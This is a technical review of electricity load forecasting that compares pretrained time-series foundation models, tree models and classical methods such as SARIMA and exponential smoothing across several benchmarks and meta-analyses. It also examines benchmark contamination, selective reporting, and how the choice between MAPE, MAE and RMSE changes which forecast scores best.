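*Modèles de Fondation et Ajustement* (Laglil, Devijver and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main designs of pretrained forecasting models, most of which are transformers. A typical forecast takes four steps.

1. Take the latest stretch of the series, called the context, and rescale it so that a country and a household are on the same footing.
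2. Cut the context into patches, which are short runs of perhaps 32 consecutive values, and turn each patch into a vector.
3. Pass the vectors through the network, which relates the patches to one another and produces outputs for the future.
4. Convert the outputs into forecasts and undo the rescaling.

Patches shorten the sequence: three weeks of 15-minute data contain 2,016 values but only 63 patches of 32 values. Google's TimesFM forecasts one patch, adds it to the context and then forecasts the next, as the SARIMA hand calculation did with the January forecast. TiRex, a recurrent model, treats future patches as missing values and fills them in, so an early error does not feed into later forecasts.

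Many of these models forecast several quantiles at each step. The 0.9 quantile is the value that load should stay below nine times out of ten. Developers train the network to predict it using pinball loss, the uneven penalty that the N-BEATS researchers adapted. For the 0.9 quantile, the penalty is 90 for a forecast 100 MW too low and 10 for one 100 MW too high, so training pushes the forecast upwards. The 0.5 quantile, or median, often serves as the single forecast.

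The length of the context limits what a pretrained model can learn about a new series. Amazon's Chronos-2 accepts 8,192 past values, which is 85 days of 15-minute data or 341 days of hourly data, so neither covers a full year. A forecaster who wants to include several past winters has to supply daily, weekly or monthly totals instead.

Some models, including Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, also accept covariates such as temperature. Without local training, they have to infer how load responds to temperature from the context and from general patterns learned in pretraining. If the context is three weeks of July data, it contains no local evidence of how load responds to frost. Fine-tuning continues the training on local data and can use a longer history. It can adjust all of the model's weights or only a small part of them.

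### The FETS benchmark

*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained models on 54 energy series in nine categories, including national load, solar output, prices and car charging. Each model received 672, 2,000 or 8,000 past values and forecast the next 96, 192 or 288, which is one to three days at the usual 15-minute resolution. With 35 forecast origins per series, each model made 17,010 forecasts.

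The rival XGBoost and random forest models were trained separately on each series, with inputs selected automatically and 250 tuning trials for each quantile. For most series with weather inputs, the only weather data used were forecasts issued at least nine hours before the forecast origin. The error measure is the normalised RMSE, which is the RMSE divided by the average absolute value of the series, so 0.05 means an error of roughly 5% of the typical level.

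| Model | All 54 series | Load (4 series) | Households (7 series) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 with covariates | 0.472 | 0.038 | 0.791 |
| TiRex-2 with covariates | 0.474 | 0.058 | 0.795 |
| Toto-2.0, past values only | 0.564 | 0.036 | 0.800 |
| Chronos-2, past values only | 0.573 | 0.041 | 0.785 |
| XGBoost, one step at a time | 0.611 | 0.063 | 0.985 |
| XGBoost, all steps at once | 0.644 | 0.052 | 0.783 |
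| Random forest | 0.696 | 0.108 | 1.00 |

These are medians over all forecasts in a column. Across the 54 series, Chronos-2 with covariates was significantly more accurate than every tree model.

The results for load are less uniform. The load category contains the total loads of Germany, France and California and the sum of two industrial sites. Chronos-2 with covariates had a 27% lower error than the better version of XGBoost. TiRex-2 with covariates did worse than that version of XGBoost, and worse than it did from past load alone, at 0.043. Covariates helped far more with solar and wind output, where they lowered Chronos-2's error from 0.562 to 0.347. The overall scores therefore make covariates look more useful for load forecasts than they are.

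For households, Chronos-2 and the better version of XGBoost were practically tied. But Chronos-2 typically underestimated total household consumption over the forecast period by about 20%, compared with 5% for that version of XGBoost. Household load has occasional high spikes, so its median lies below its mean. Chronos-2 forecasts the median, whereas Obermeier and colleagues trained this version of XGBoost on squared error, which targets the mean. A supplier buying energy for many households would need to correct Chronos-2's underestimate. For the load category, Chronos-2's typical bias was close to zero.

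The evidence on load is limited because the test period is only 4,500 values long, which is 47 days for most series and 16 days for California's five-minute data. The researchers also tuned the tree models on at most the last 5,000 training values, about 52 days of 15-minute data, before training them on the full history. Tuning on data from several seasons might have made the tree models more accurate.

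Obermeier and colleagues deliberately left out statistical models. The only classical method in the benchmark is a seasonal naive forecast that repeats the previous day, which they use to scale other error measures. On load, Chronos-2's mean absolute error was typically 39% of the naive forecast's, and the better XGBoost version's was 46%. The naive forecast is easy to beat on national load because it repeats Sunday's load on Monday. SARIMA or ETS with a weekly season would be a much stronger baseline.

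### Larger groups and longer horizons

Combining many users makes load far easier to forecast. The table gives the median normalised RMSE of Chronos-2 with covariates.

| Series | Error |
|---|---|
| Germany | 0.027 |
| France | 0.027 |
| California | 0.029 |
| Two industrial sites combined | 0.25 |
| Ten households combined | 0.35 |
| Three single households | 0.77 to 1.39 |

In a separate test, Obermeier and colleagues added together the loads of more and more households, industrial sites and charging stations, and the errors of both Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 fell consistently. Errors differ much more between these series than between good models on the same series, so studies of buildings are hard to compare with studies of countries.

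Errors also grow with the horizon. With 2,000 past values and all nine categories pooled, Chronos-2's error was 0.416 one day ahead, 0.453 two days ahead and 0.483 three days ahead. XGBoost's errors were 0.522, 0.574 and 0.620, so Chronos-2's were 20 to 22% lower. The errors kept rising on all the datasets as the horizon was extended to 1,000 steps, the longest Chronos-2 supports. That covers about ten days of 15-minute data or six weeks of hourly data, whereas an hourly forecast for a year has 8,760 steps.

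Lengthening the context helped only up to about 2,000 values, or three weeks. Obermeier and colleagues conclude that a few weeks of measurements can be enough for a competitive forecast. That is plausible for the next three days, since three weeks contain 21 daily cycles and three weekly ones. But a few weeks can't be enough to forecast next winter's load unless the model has learned the yearly pattern elsewhere.

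### Exact and noisy covariates

Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, compared day-ahead forecasts from four pretrained models with those from four networks trained on local data. They used hourly data from three North American systems: New England (2015 to 2019), an anonymous utility (1987 to 1991) and California (2021 to 2025). They kept the last year of each dataset for testing. The table gives the MAPE of selected models when no future covariates were available.

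| Model | New England | Utility | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 3.23% | 2.69% | 2.55% |
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 3.44% | 2.86% | 2.72% |
| Moirai 2.0, zero-shot | 3.52% | 3.06% | 2.85% |
| TimesFM 2.5, zero-shot | 3.91% | 3.38% | 3.27% |
| TimesNet, trained locally | 4.02% | 3.14% | 3.08% |
| DLinear, trained locally | 4.34% | 4.18% | 3.76% |

TimesNet is a convolutional network that rearranges a series according to its strongest cycles, and DLinear is a simple linear model. Even without local training, Chronos-2 had errors 9 to 14% lower than TimesNet's.

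This lead may be slightly inflated. Kaljevic and colleagues tried several context lengths for each pretrained model, from 256 hours up to its maximum, and kept the one with the lowest errors. They don't say whether they measured those errors on validation or test data. If they used the test year, Chronos-2's reported result is the best of six on that year. The locally trained networks always had 168 hours of context, and the researchers chose the networks' main settings using only New England data.

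They then supplied future covariates to the three models that could use them. To imitate imperfect forecasts, they fitted an ARIMA model to each covariate, measured the standard deviation σ of its errors, and added random noise with standard deviation λσ to the true values, so λ = 0 means perfect knowledge. The study used ARIMA only for this purpose. The table gives the MAPE for fine-tuned Chronos-2 first, then for TimesNet.

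| Noise λ | New England | Utility | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67% / 1.91% | 1.99% / 2.24% | 2.13% / 2.40% |
| 0.5 | 1.94% / 1.98% | 2.21% / 2.32% | 2.32% / 2.43% |
| 1 | 2.46% / 2.19% | 2.58% / 2.47% | 2.60% / 2.50% |
| 5 | 7.29% / 5.17% | 5.62% / 5.33% | 3.75% / 3.72% |

TimesNet overtakes Chronos-2 between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 in all three systems. In California at λ = 1, Chronos-2 would have done slightly better without future covariates, at 2.55%. Kaljevic and colleagues suggest that TimesNet is more robust because strong cycles are less sensitive to random noise, but they did not test this explanation.

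It is unclear which noise level is realistic, because the added noise is independent from hour to hour, while a real temperature forecast that is too warm at noon is usually too warm at one o'clock. The FETS results suggest that real weather-forecast errors matter little at this range. When Obermeier and colleagues replaced near-ideal weather forecasts with those available in time, Chronos-2's error stayed at 0.025 on German load and rose from 0.025 to 0.026 on French load.

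New England's results need separate treatment because the covariates there include the operator's day-ahead estimate of demand, so the models were partly correcting an existing load forecast. This probably explains why exact covariates cut the MAPE of fine-tuned Chronos-2 by 48% in New England, but by 26% for the utility and 16% in California. Kaljevic and colleagues did not add noise to the operator's estimate, so the rows for λ above zero do not reflect uncertainty in all the inputs. They also don't report the estimate's accuracy, so readers can't tell how much the models improved on it.

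The study does not include SARIMA, ETS, GAMs or boosted trees. Its results favour Chronos-2 over several other neural networks, but they are not direct evidence for choosing between classical and machine-learning methods.

### Why another assessment found the errors too high

Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, judged zero-shot forecasting much less favourably. They report errors from 7.7% to over 14%, a range that includes solar and wind output, and call them "far too high for practical grid operations". For day-ahead load in the zones of the Texas grid, the five models' mean absolute errors were 7.8% to 12.3%.

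Za'ter and Hodge also divide the error by peak load, so their percentages are not on the same scale as MAPE. If average load is 60% of the peak, an error of 7.8% of the peak is 13% of average load. This makes the disagreement with Kaljevic and colleagues, who reported zero-shot MAPEs of 2.7 to 4.0%, larger than the difference between the published percentages.

The length of the context is a likely cause. Za'ter and Hodge used five-minute data and set the context to twice the horizon, or about two days. A forecast for Monday would then rely only on Saturday and Sunday, with no data from a recent working day. Some models could not accept even two days. Tiny Time Mixer, which had the highest error, was limited to 256 values, or about 21 hours. Kaljevic and colleagues supplied at least 256 hours, almost eleven days.

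The lack of covariates cannot explain most of the difference, because TimesFM 2.5 also used past load alone in the North American study and its MAPE was below 4% in every system. However, TimesFM 2.5 is newer than the version Za'ter and Hodge tested. System size is a weaker explanation. New England and California use more electricity than the average Texas zone, which makes them easier to forecast, but the anonymous utility uses less and its MAPE was also low. The longer context and the newer version probably both contributed, but the published results don't show how much each did.

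Za'ter and Hodge found that training on local data reduced the pretrained models' load errors to between 2.8 and 3.1% of the peak. Three transformers trained from scratch had errors of 3.1 to 3.2%, a convolutional network 3.6% and an LSTM 3.8%. With only a fifth of the training year, the gap was wider, at 5.1 to 5.3% for the pretrained models and 6.4 to 9.2% for the others. Pretraining is thus most useful when local data are scarce. With 20% of the data, even the best pretrained model had a larger load error (5.1%) than the LSTM trained on all of it (3.8%), although Za'ter and Hodge write that pretrained models often did better in this comparison.

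### Conflicting results on fine-tuning

Kaljevic and colleagues also found that fine-tuning lowered Chronos-2's MAPE by about 6% in all three systems when there were no future covariates. Obermeier and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved forecasts for only 16 of 54 series and made them much worse for the easiest ones. The error on German load rose from 0.027 to 0.160. They suggest that the model overfitted the local data or lost general patterns learned in pretraining.

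Their own checks point to another explanation. They repeated the fine-tuning with the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, cut to one hundredth. Adjustments that small should leave the model almost unchanged after 1,000 steps, so its errors should have matched the zero-shot version's. Instead, in the setting they checked, the error on German load was 74% higher than zero-shot, exactly as with the original learning rate. A difference in the inputs or in how the two versions ran therefore more likely explains the higher error than damage from training does, so the FETS results are weak evidence against fine-tuning for load.

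### Where ARIMA, ETS and longer horizons come in

Obermeier and colleagues leave the evaluation of statistical models to general benchmarks such as GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, which compare methods on series from many fields. The part of GIFT-Eval that Laglil and colleagues used contains 144,000 series from seven fields, at ten sampling frequencies. However, Obermeier and colleagues count only four energy datasets in GIFT-Eval. An average over fields such as sales, traffic and weather could therefore place ARIMA or ETS well behind the pretrained models and still be weak evidence about electricity.

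A useful comparison would report scores for each electricity series and horizon separately. It would also need carefully chosen SARIMA models, not only automatic defaults like those in the European monthly study. Labels such as "long-term" can be misleading, because a benchmark's long horizon may be only a few weeks of hourly data.

None of the three energy studies tested forecasts of monthly or yearly load. The European monthly data would suit such a test, because results for SARIMA, ETS and N-BEATS already exist and 24 years of monthly values fit into a pretrained model's context. A model given only four or five years would have to rely heavily on yearly patterns learned in pretraining. But the outcomes for 2014 have been public for more than a decade, so they may be in the pretraining data.

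### Contamination and live tests

Contamination occurs when a model's pretraining data include some of the series later used to test it. The forecast is then not zero-shot, because the model may have partly memorized the values it is predicting. The person running the test may be unable to detect this leakage, since someone else trained the model.

Overlap between pretraining and test data has already affected a major benchmark. Laglil and colleagues report that Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM-2.0 were pretrained on part of the GIFT-Eval data used for training and testing. The two models' zero-shot scores are therefore unreliable for some series. Laglil and colleagues limited the problem by comparing each model only with its own fine-tuned version, which had the same pretraining.

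Obermeier and colleagues checked their 54 series against the pretraining sources that developers have disclosed and found no matches. The closest was a set of Spanish data from ENTSO-E. They also repeated the comparison on the series least likely to have leaked, such as private industrial load and recently released grid measurements. TiRex-2 and Chronos-2 still led, with errors of 0.36 and 0.38, compared with 0.46 for XGBoost. The load results are also reassuring, because Toto-2.0 had the lowest error and its developers excluded all public time series from its pretraining.

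Such checks depend on what developers disclose, and they can miss indirect contamination. A model that was not trained on French load may have been trained on Belgian load or temperatures from the same cold week. The safest test uses only dates after the model's release. TS-Arena, a public platform that began with energy data, meets this condition by registering each forecast before the outcome exists. As Obermeier and colleagues describe it, the platform does not yet support covariates or systematically compare pretrained models with methods such as XGBoost.

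Live testing works well for day-ahead forecasts, which yield hundreds of results within a year, but it is much slower for medium-term forecasts. If researchers register a forecast for all of 2027 this December, they will not have all the results until January 2028, and they will have tested the model on only one year.

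## Pooling the error figures of published studies

Averaging the errors from many studies might cancel out the peculiarities of each one. Two reviews averaged MAPE, which has no units. One concludes that machine learning is more accurate, although its own averages favour classical methods. The other finds certain neural networks best for households but reports mixed results for whole power systems. Neither provides much evidence on forecasts of weeks to a year, because the first mixes all horizons and the second stops at one week.

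### Averages of each paper's best model

Vivas, Allende-Cid and Salas (2020), in *A Systematic Review of Statistical and Machine Learning Methods*, collected 164 papers published between 2005 and early 2020. They recorded 257 MAPE values, each from the best model a paper proposed. They concluded that machine-learning models with outside variables, such as weather or economic data, tend to be more accurate, but their averages for individual methods suggest the opposite.

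| Method | Papers | Average MAPE | Average without four power-plant papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 8 | 1.57% | 1.57% |
| ARIMA and SARIMA | 8 | 3.21% | 0.8 to 2.2% |
| Neural networks | 27 | 3.78% | 2.5 to 3.3% |
| Support vector machines | 13 | 4.33% | 0.5 to 3.0% |

These averages are fragile, because removing a single solar paper could move support vector machines from last place to first. Some papers in the pool forecast the output of solar, wind or hydroelectric plants rather than load. The last column leaves out the four papers behind the table's averages that forecast solar or hydroelectric output and have errors above 10%. Its averages are ranges because the review gives only a range for each of those errors, and they assume that each paper counts once.

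The forecasting tasks in the remaining papers also differ greatly in difficulty. Of the eight papers on regression, one forecasts load five minutes ahead, when it has hardly had time to change, and two make long-term forecasts for planning. Among the 21 accurate papers that combine machine learning with other techniques and use outside variables, the lowest MAPE is 0.22%, for a series of 25 annual values from India, and the highest is 8.87%, for the hourly load of one Turkish district. These figures mostly reflect how hard each series is to forecast.

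Recording only each paper's best model also distorts the averages. Suppose ARIMA has an error of 1.5% on an easy series and 5% on a hard one, while a neural network has errors of 1.6% and 4%. If each series is in a separate paper that proposes the more accurate model, the review records 1.5% for ARIMA and 4% for the network. But the network's average error over both series is lower, at 2.8% against 3.25% for ARIMA. The low averages for regression and ARIMA could arise in the same way, because the review leaves out their errors in papers where they were baselines and lost.

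The evidence for machine learning in the review is no stronger. Vivas and colleagues tested whether machine learning had a lower average error than classical models and obtained a p-value of 0.073, so the difference was not significant. They also note that 99 machine-learning papers had errors below 10%, compared with 52 classical ones, but they had about twice as many machine-learning papers, so the shares are 90% for machine learning and 96% for classical models. These counts are hard to check because the review lists the same 20 papers under both families, apparently by mistake.

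The difference between models with and without outside variables was much clearer, with a p-value of 0.0006. That fits the large effect of weather data in the Australian study. But the comparison is between different papers, and those that use weather or economic data may also forecast easier series.

### Comparing models within each study

Hopf, Hartstang and Staake (2023), in *Meta-Regression Analysis of Errors in Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting*, avoided part of this problem by recording every model in a study, including the losers. They collected 421 models from 59 studies with horizons of up to a week. Almost three quarters of the models forecast one day ahead. A meta-regression is a regression whose data points are published results, and theirs has the form

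MAPEᵢ = aₛ + bₘ + eᵢ

where i is a model in study s that uses method m. The intercept aₛ is specific to the study, bₘ is the effect of the method compared with linear regression, and eᵢ is what remains. Hopf and colleagues gave more weight to studies with more data.

The intercept accounts for whatever all the models in a study share, such as the region, the test period and usually the horizon. If a study of national load reports errors of 2% for regression and 1.5% for an LSTM, and a study of households reports 40% and 30%, the meta-regression compares 1.5% with 2% and 30% with 40%. A plain average would also compare the first study's regression with the second study's LSTM, which the meta-regression never does.

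It cannot account for differences in how the models within a study were treated. If only one model is given weather data from the test year, as probably happened in the Australian comparison, the advantage this gives it is counted as an effect of the method. The same is true if the researchers tune one model more carefully than the others.

The example also shows a problem with measuring effects in percentage points. The LSTM's error is 25% lower than regression's in both studies, but the difference is half a point for national load and ten points for households. With equal weights, the average is 5.25 points, which is far from the difference in either study. Comparing ratios of errors would avoid this problem.

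The clearest result is that forecasts for individual consumers, such as households and buildings, had a MAPE 25.2 percentage points higher than forecasts for whole systems (standard error 4.2). Part of this gap arises because MAPE becomes very large when load is close to zero. Because each study has its own intercept, the estimate comes only from studies with forecasts at more than one level of aggregation.

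Hopf and colleagues found no significant effect of the horizon in their meta-regression, but this is weak evidence that the horizon doesn't matter. The estimated MAPE was 0.6 points higher for day-ahead than for hour-ahead forecasts, with a standard error of 5.4, so the data are compatible with anything from about 10 points lower to 11 points higher. The estimated effect of a forecast's time step is implausibly large. Error falls by 0.39 points for each half-hour added to the step, so going from half-hourly to daily values would lower the MAPE by 18 points, more than the average of 16 for all 421 models.

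### Why the system-level ranking is doubtful

The effects of the methods differ sharply between levels. The table gives the change in MAPE compared with linear regression, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. "Combined" means the summed load of several consumers.

| Method | Individual | Combined | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series models (ARIMA, SARIMA and others) | −2.7 (12.7) | −3.0 (2.5) | −2.8 (1.2) |
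| Exponential smoothing | −6.6 (15.9) | −3.7 (2.8) | +5.2 (2.1) |
| Support vector machines | −1.8 (13.3) | −3.6 (3.0) | −4.9 (1.3) |
| Networks with one hidden layer | +3.3 (11.4) | −0.8 (2.5) | −3.6 (1.3) |
| Deep networks | −15.4 (13.3) | −8.3 (2.6) | +4.8 (1.2) |
| LSTM | −27.5 (11.6) | −8.7 (3.0) | no estimate |
| Hybrids with a neural network | −34.9 (15.8) | −8.4 (2.9) | −1.3 (5.0) |
| Simple benchmarks | −19.9 (14.2) | +1.5 (2.8) | +1.4 (2.2) |

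Hopf and colleagues conclude that LSTMs and hybrids are best for both individual and combined loads. For individual consumers, this partly reflects how badly regression did. Simple benchmarks had an estimated MAPE 20 points lower than regression's, and the LSTM's lead over those benchmarks is only 7.6 points, less than the standard error of either estimate. The evidence is better for combined loads, where the LSTM's lead over both regression and the benchmarks is large compared with the standard errors.

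For whole systems, the order changes, and neither classical models nor machine learning is consistently better. Support vector machines and small neural networks did slightly better than time-series models, which had a MAPE 7.6 points lower than deep networks. Exponential smoothing, the other main classical method, came last.

A gap of 7.6 points is also too large to be typical. *Data analytics in the electricity sector* (vom Scheidt, Medinová and colleagues, 2020) reports that short-term studies of whole systems usually have MAPEs between 0.4% and 3%. Two methods within that range can't differ by more than 2.6 points, so a few studies with unusually large errors must account for much of the estimate.

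The column is based on few studies in any case. Hopf and colleagues report 147 system-level models but not how many studies these came from. Their fit statistics imply about 20 studies, and only those that tested both time-series models and deep networks compare the two directly. Only one study used an LSTM, so the meta-regression could not separate the method's effect from that study's intercept. The standard errors are probably also too small, because Hopf and colleagues adjusted them for unequal variance but apparently not for the similarity of errors within a study.

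### Oversized networks and weak tests

Researchers criticised such comparisons long before anyone pooled them. Hippert, Pedreira and Souza (2001), in *Neural networks for short-term load forecasting*, examined 40 papers from leading electrical engineering journals of the 1990s and asked why experts remained sceptical despite many reported successes. The two main weaknesses they found were that most of the networks seemed too large for their data and that most of the tests were inadequate.

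The networks that forecast all 24 hours of the next day at once were especially large. One with 50 inputs, 30 hidden units and 24 outputs has 51 × 30 + 31 × 24 = 2,274 weights, but a year of data provides only 365 days to train it. Hippert and colleagues expected networks like this to fit the training data closely and forecast new data badly. None of the 40 papers used regularisation, a penalty on complexity that limits overfitting.

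Only ten of the 40 papers compared their networks with standard linear models, and none reported the error of a naive forecast, so a reader could not tell whether a MAPE of 2% reflected a good model or an easy series. Most papers also used observed weather instead of weather forecasts and gave few details about the errors beyond the MAPE. One paper reported that linear models did better than its networks.

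The two criticisms did not hold up equally well. Hippert, Bunn and Souza (2005) tested the first in *Large neural networks for electricity load forecasting* by comparing large networks with regression-based and other methods on hourly demand. The large networks performed well, so having more weights than training days did not necessarily ruin a forecast. One likely reason is that each day provides 24 values to learn from, so a year contains 8,760 target values, though they are closely related.

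Counting weights can also exaggerate a network's complexity, as Hippert and Taylor (2010), in *An evaluation of Bayesian techniques for controlling model complexity and selecting inputs*, explain. Each hidden unit passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, which is almost straight near its middle. If the weights are small, the unit stays in that part of the curve and the whole network behaves much like a linear regression. Regularisation encourages this by minimising

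Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σw²

where w stands for the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large network with a suitable λ can therefore be simpler in practice than a small one without a penalty.

Later work gave more support to the criticism of testing. Taylor, de Menezes and McSharry (2006), in *A comparison of univariate methods for forecasting electricity demand*, noted that many papers still reported low errors for neural networks without running standard methods on the same data. They compared a neural network with standard methods on data for Rio de Janeiro and for England and Wales, using 20 weeks to estimate each method and 10 weeks to test it. None of the methods used weather data, and the forecasts reached up to one day ahead.

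Exponential smoothing with a daily and a weekly season gave the best results overall, ahead of a neural network and an ARIMA model with the same two seasons. The network was not oversized. For Rio, its 217 weights were fitted to 3,360 hourly observations, and Taylor and colleagues used regularisation. But the test covered only ten weeks of each of two series, and Taylor had developed the winning method three years earlier.

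### Later reviews

By 2020, researchers were testing their models more carefully. Vom Scheidt and colleagues reviewed 205 influential studies of data analysis in the electricity sector, many of them on load forecasting. In short-term forecasting of system load, all but four studies compared their method with at least one benchmark, and testing on new data had become standard. But most still used a single data set, and few reported how long their models took to run.

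Benchmarks were weaker for horizons beyond a week, which vom Scheidt and colleagues call long-term. Studies with a clear benchmark usually used linear regression. Most of the others compared the proposed model with different versions of itself. This can show that a modification helps, but the best version could still be worse than SARIMA. The reviewers selected studies largely by citations, so less-cited papers may have had even weaker benchmarks.

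The best methods in the short-term studies that covered several data sets were rather different from those in the single-series papers. Vom Scheidt and colleagues list four, all fairly simple: partial least-squares regression (a linear method), two kernel methods of the kind used in the European monthly study, and exponential smoothing with two seasonal cycles. But these results come from two papers, one by Dudek and one by Taylor and McSharry, and researchers on both papers have also proposed methods of these types.

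In *Deep learning for time series forecasting* (2021), Gasparin and colleagues wrote that the literature still lacked a sound comparison that included both deep learning and traditional methods. They tested deep networks on four data sets, forecasting one day ahead.

When Hopf and colleagues assembled their data in 2023, they could use only 45 of 79 candidate papers from earlier reviews. Some of the others did not report MAPE, showed it only as bars in a graph or did not give the amount of data. Papers also rarely stated how much their errors varied, so readers often can't judge whether one model's small lead over another could be due to chance. These reviews do not count how many papers omit their code or do not test differences for significance.

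### Why proposed methods usually win

Researchers who propose a method usually tune it more carefully than its rivals, and they have more reason to publish if it wins. Publishing mainly the wins is called selective reporting, and it can happen without dishonesty. For example, a researcher whose new network loses to SARIMA may reasonably decide to improve the network before writing anything.

Suppose a new method and a baseline are equally accurate in the long run, but the difference between their MAPEs varies by chance from study to study, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If researchers publish only when the new method wins, its average published lead is 0.4 points. If they also try five versions and choose the one that does best on the test data, and the versions' results are independent, at least one version beats the baseline 97% of the time, and the best is on average 0.6 points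 more accurate. Real versions resemble one another, so the effect is usually smaller, but many published leads in load forecasting are also below 0.6 points.

Pooling such papers doesn't remove the bias. Each study's intercept adjusts for how easy or difficult its series is to forecast, but the new method's undeserved lead over the baseline remains in every study. Adding more such studies would only make the estimate of that lead more precise.

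The bias probably works against classical methods more often than for them. Hopf and colleagues observe that time-series models mostly serve as reference models in the studies they collected. Such a bias would help explain why no plain classical model came first in the 31 studies that Çağlayan-Akay and Topal list. It also makes selective reporting a less likely explanation for the good system-level result for time-series models, although the small number of studies remains a problem.

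Medical reviewers look for signs of missing results by checking whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones. This check requires a measure of uncertainty for each result, which load forecasting papers rarely provide. A review could still reduce the bias by recording which method each paper proposed and leaving that method out. If researchers propose a new hybrid and use SARIMA and a standard LSTM as baselines, they have little reason to favour either baseline. The comparison between the two baselines would then be more trustworthy than the paper's main result, provided both received similar tuning.

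## What MAPE and other error measures reward

Reviewers pool MAPE across studies because it has no units, but the choice of error measure also affects which forecast is best. Two forecasters who agree on the probability distribution of load may still need to give different forecasts if one wants a low MAPE and the other a low RMSE. A ranking of methods therefore depends partly on which point of that distribution each method forecasts.

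### One uncertain load, several best forecasts

Suppose a load is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150 MW, and the forecaster must give a single number.

| Forecast (MW) | MAPE | MAE (MW) | RMSE (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.9% | 50.0 | 64.5 |
| 100 | 44.4% | 33.3 | 40.8 |
| 150 | 83.3% | 50.0 | 64.5 |

If the load is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150 MW, forecasting 50 MW gives percentage errors of 0, 50 and 66.7%, which average 38.9%. Forecasting 100 MW gives 100, 0 and 33.3%, which average 44.4%. The lowest possible load therefore gets a better MAPE than the middle one, although it is too low two times out of three. Kolassa explains on the statistics forum Cross Validated that, if neither load nor forecast can be negative, a forecast that is too low is never off by more than 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any percentage.

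The median of the possible loads is the forecast that minimises the expected absolute error. Raising a forecast by 1 MW reduces the absolute error by 1 MW if the load turns out higher and adds 1 MW if it turns out lower, and these effects balance at the median, where the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected squared error is instead lowest at the mean. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025), a study of electricity prices, uses RMSE as its main measure because the mean is usually what matters to a market.

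MAPE divides each absolute error by the outcome, so errors on low outcomes count for more. In the example, the weights 1/50, 1/100 and 1/150 are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 2. The 50 MW outcome therefore has 55% of the total weight, which makes it the weighted median. *Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2015) shows that training a model on MAPE likewise amounts to a weighted absolute-error regression.

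Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how badly an error measure can mislead. He simulated a volatile asset price and compared a "statistician", who knew the process and forecast its true mean each day, with a "pessimist", who always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and about one eighteenth of the statistician's MAPE. The statistician did better on squared error, which favours forecasts of the mean (5.07 against 7.61). Kolassa (2020) applied the same reasoning to forecasting competitions in a commentary on M4, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*.

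### How large the bias is for electricity load

Load is far less volatile than Gneiting's asset price, so the bias is often small. If load is lognormal and its logarithm has standard deviation σ, the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, and the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is exp(−σ²) times the median. A σ of 0.05 is plausible for a national grid and 0.5 for a household.

| Forecast | Distance from median, σ = 0.05 | MAPE, σ = 0.05 | Distance from median, σ = 0.5 | MAPE, σ = 0.5 |
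|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.13% | 4.00% | +13% | 50.5% |
| Median | 0 | 3.99% | 0 | 43.4% |
| Best for MAPE | −0.25% | 3.99% | −22% | 38.3% |

All three forecasts use the same knowledge of the load. For the household, the forecast aimed at MAPE has a 24% lower MAPE than the mean forecast but a 16% higher RMSE.

The choice of error measure can favour one family of methods. Standard software usually fits SARIMA and exponential smoothing by criteria that aim at the mean, whereas the developer of a neural network can choose almost any loss function. If a researcher trains a network on MAPE, leaves SARIMA on its usual criterion and scores both by MAPE, the network has an advantage unrelated to how well it models the load. A network trained on squared error is at a disadvantage if it is scored by MAPE against a method that forecasts the median.

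For national load the advantage is about 0.01 percentage points, so it can explain hardly any of the 1.27-point lead that N-BEATS, trained on a tilted version of MAPE, had over ETS in the European monthly data. In household studies, however, the choice of loss function may explain part of the ranking, as with Chronos-2, whose median forecasts fell well short of total household consumption.

Forecasters can often remove the mismatch after fitting. An analyst who fits SARIMA to the logarithm of load and converts the forecast back with the exponential function gets the median. If the lognormal assumption is reasonable, multiplying the median by exp(σ²/2) gives the mean, and multiplying it by exp(−σ²) gives the forecast that minimizes expected MAPE.

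Selecting a model by an error measure has the same effect as training on that measure. As R-bloggers' *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) points out, choosing the model with the lowest MAE favours forecasts close to the median, whatever criterion the analyst used to fit the candidates. Choosing among SARIMA models by MAPE likewise favours those that forecast low.

### Loads near zero

Percentage errors become unusable as load approaches zero. This was once mainly a problem for households and small substations, but rooftop solar has extended it to whole regions. Grid operators forecast the demand that remains after rooftop solar, because power stations have to supply it. In South Australia this demand fell to 21 MW over one half-hour and below zero over five minutes, according to RenewEconomy's *Rooftop PV takes a bite out of everyone’s lunch*. Energy-Storage.news' *Grid security trumps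 battery storage economics as AEMO directs Torrens Island operations* reports a total of 112 hours of negative demand in the state. Demand on the state's distribution network reached −236 MW on 16 October 2022, the network company, SA Power Networks, reported in *SA network sets a new mark for negative demand* (2022).

If a forecaster predicts 121 MW for a half-hour in which demand is 21 MW, the 100 MW error counts as 476% and adds almost 10 percentage points to the day's MAPE. At a demand of 1,500 MW, the same error would count as 6.7%. When demand is negative, the usual formula divides the error by the absolute value of demand, and the resulting percentage means little. A forecast of 50 MW when demand is −50 MW counts as a 200% error, the same as a forecast of 150 MW when demand is 50 MW.

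The percentage error is undefined when demand is zero. Kolassa notes that some software drops such periods, so forecasts of 100 and 1,000 count the same in those periods. Kolassa (2023) warns in *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact* that the treatment of zeros strongly affects both the MAPE and the forecast that minimises it.

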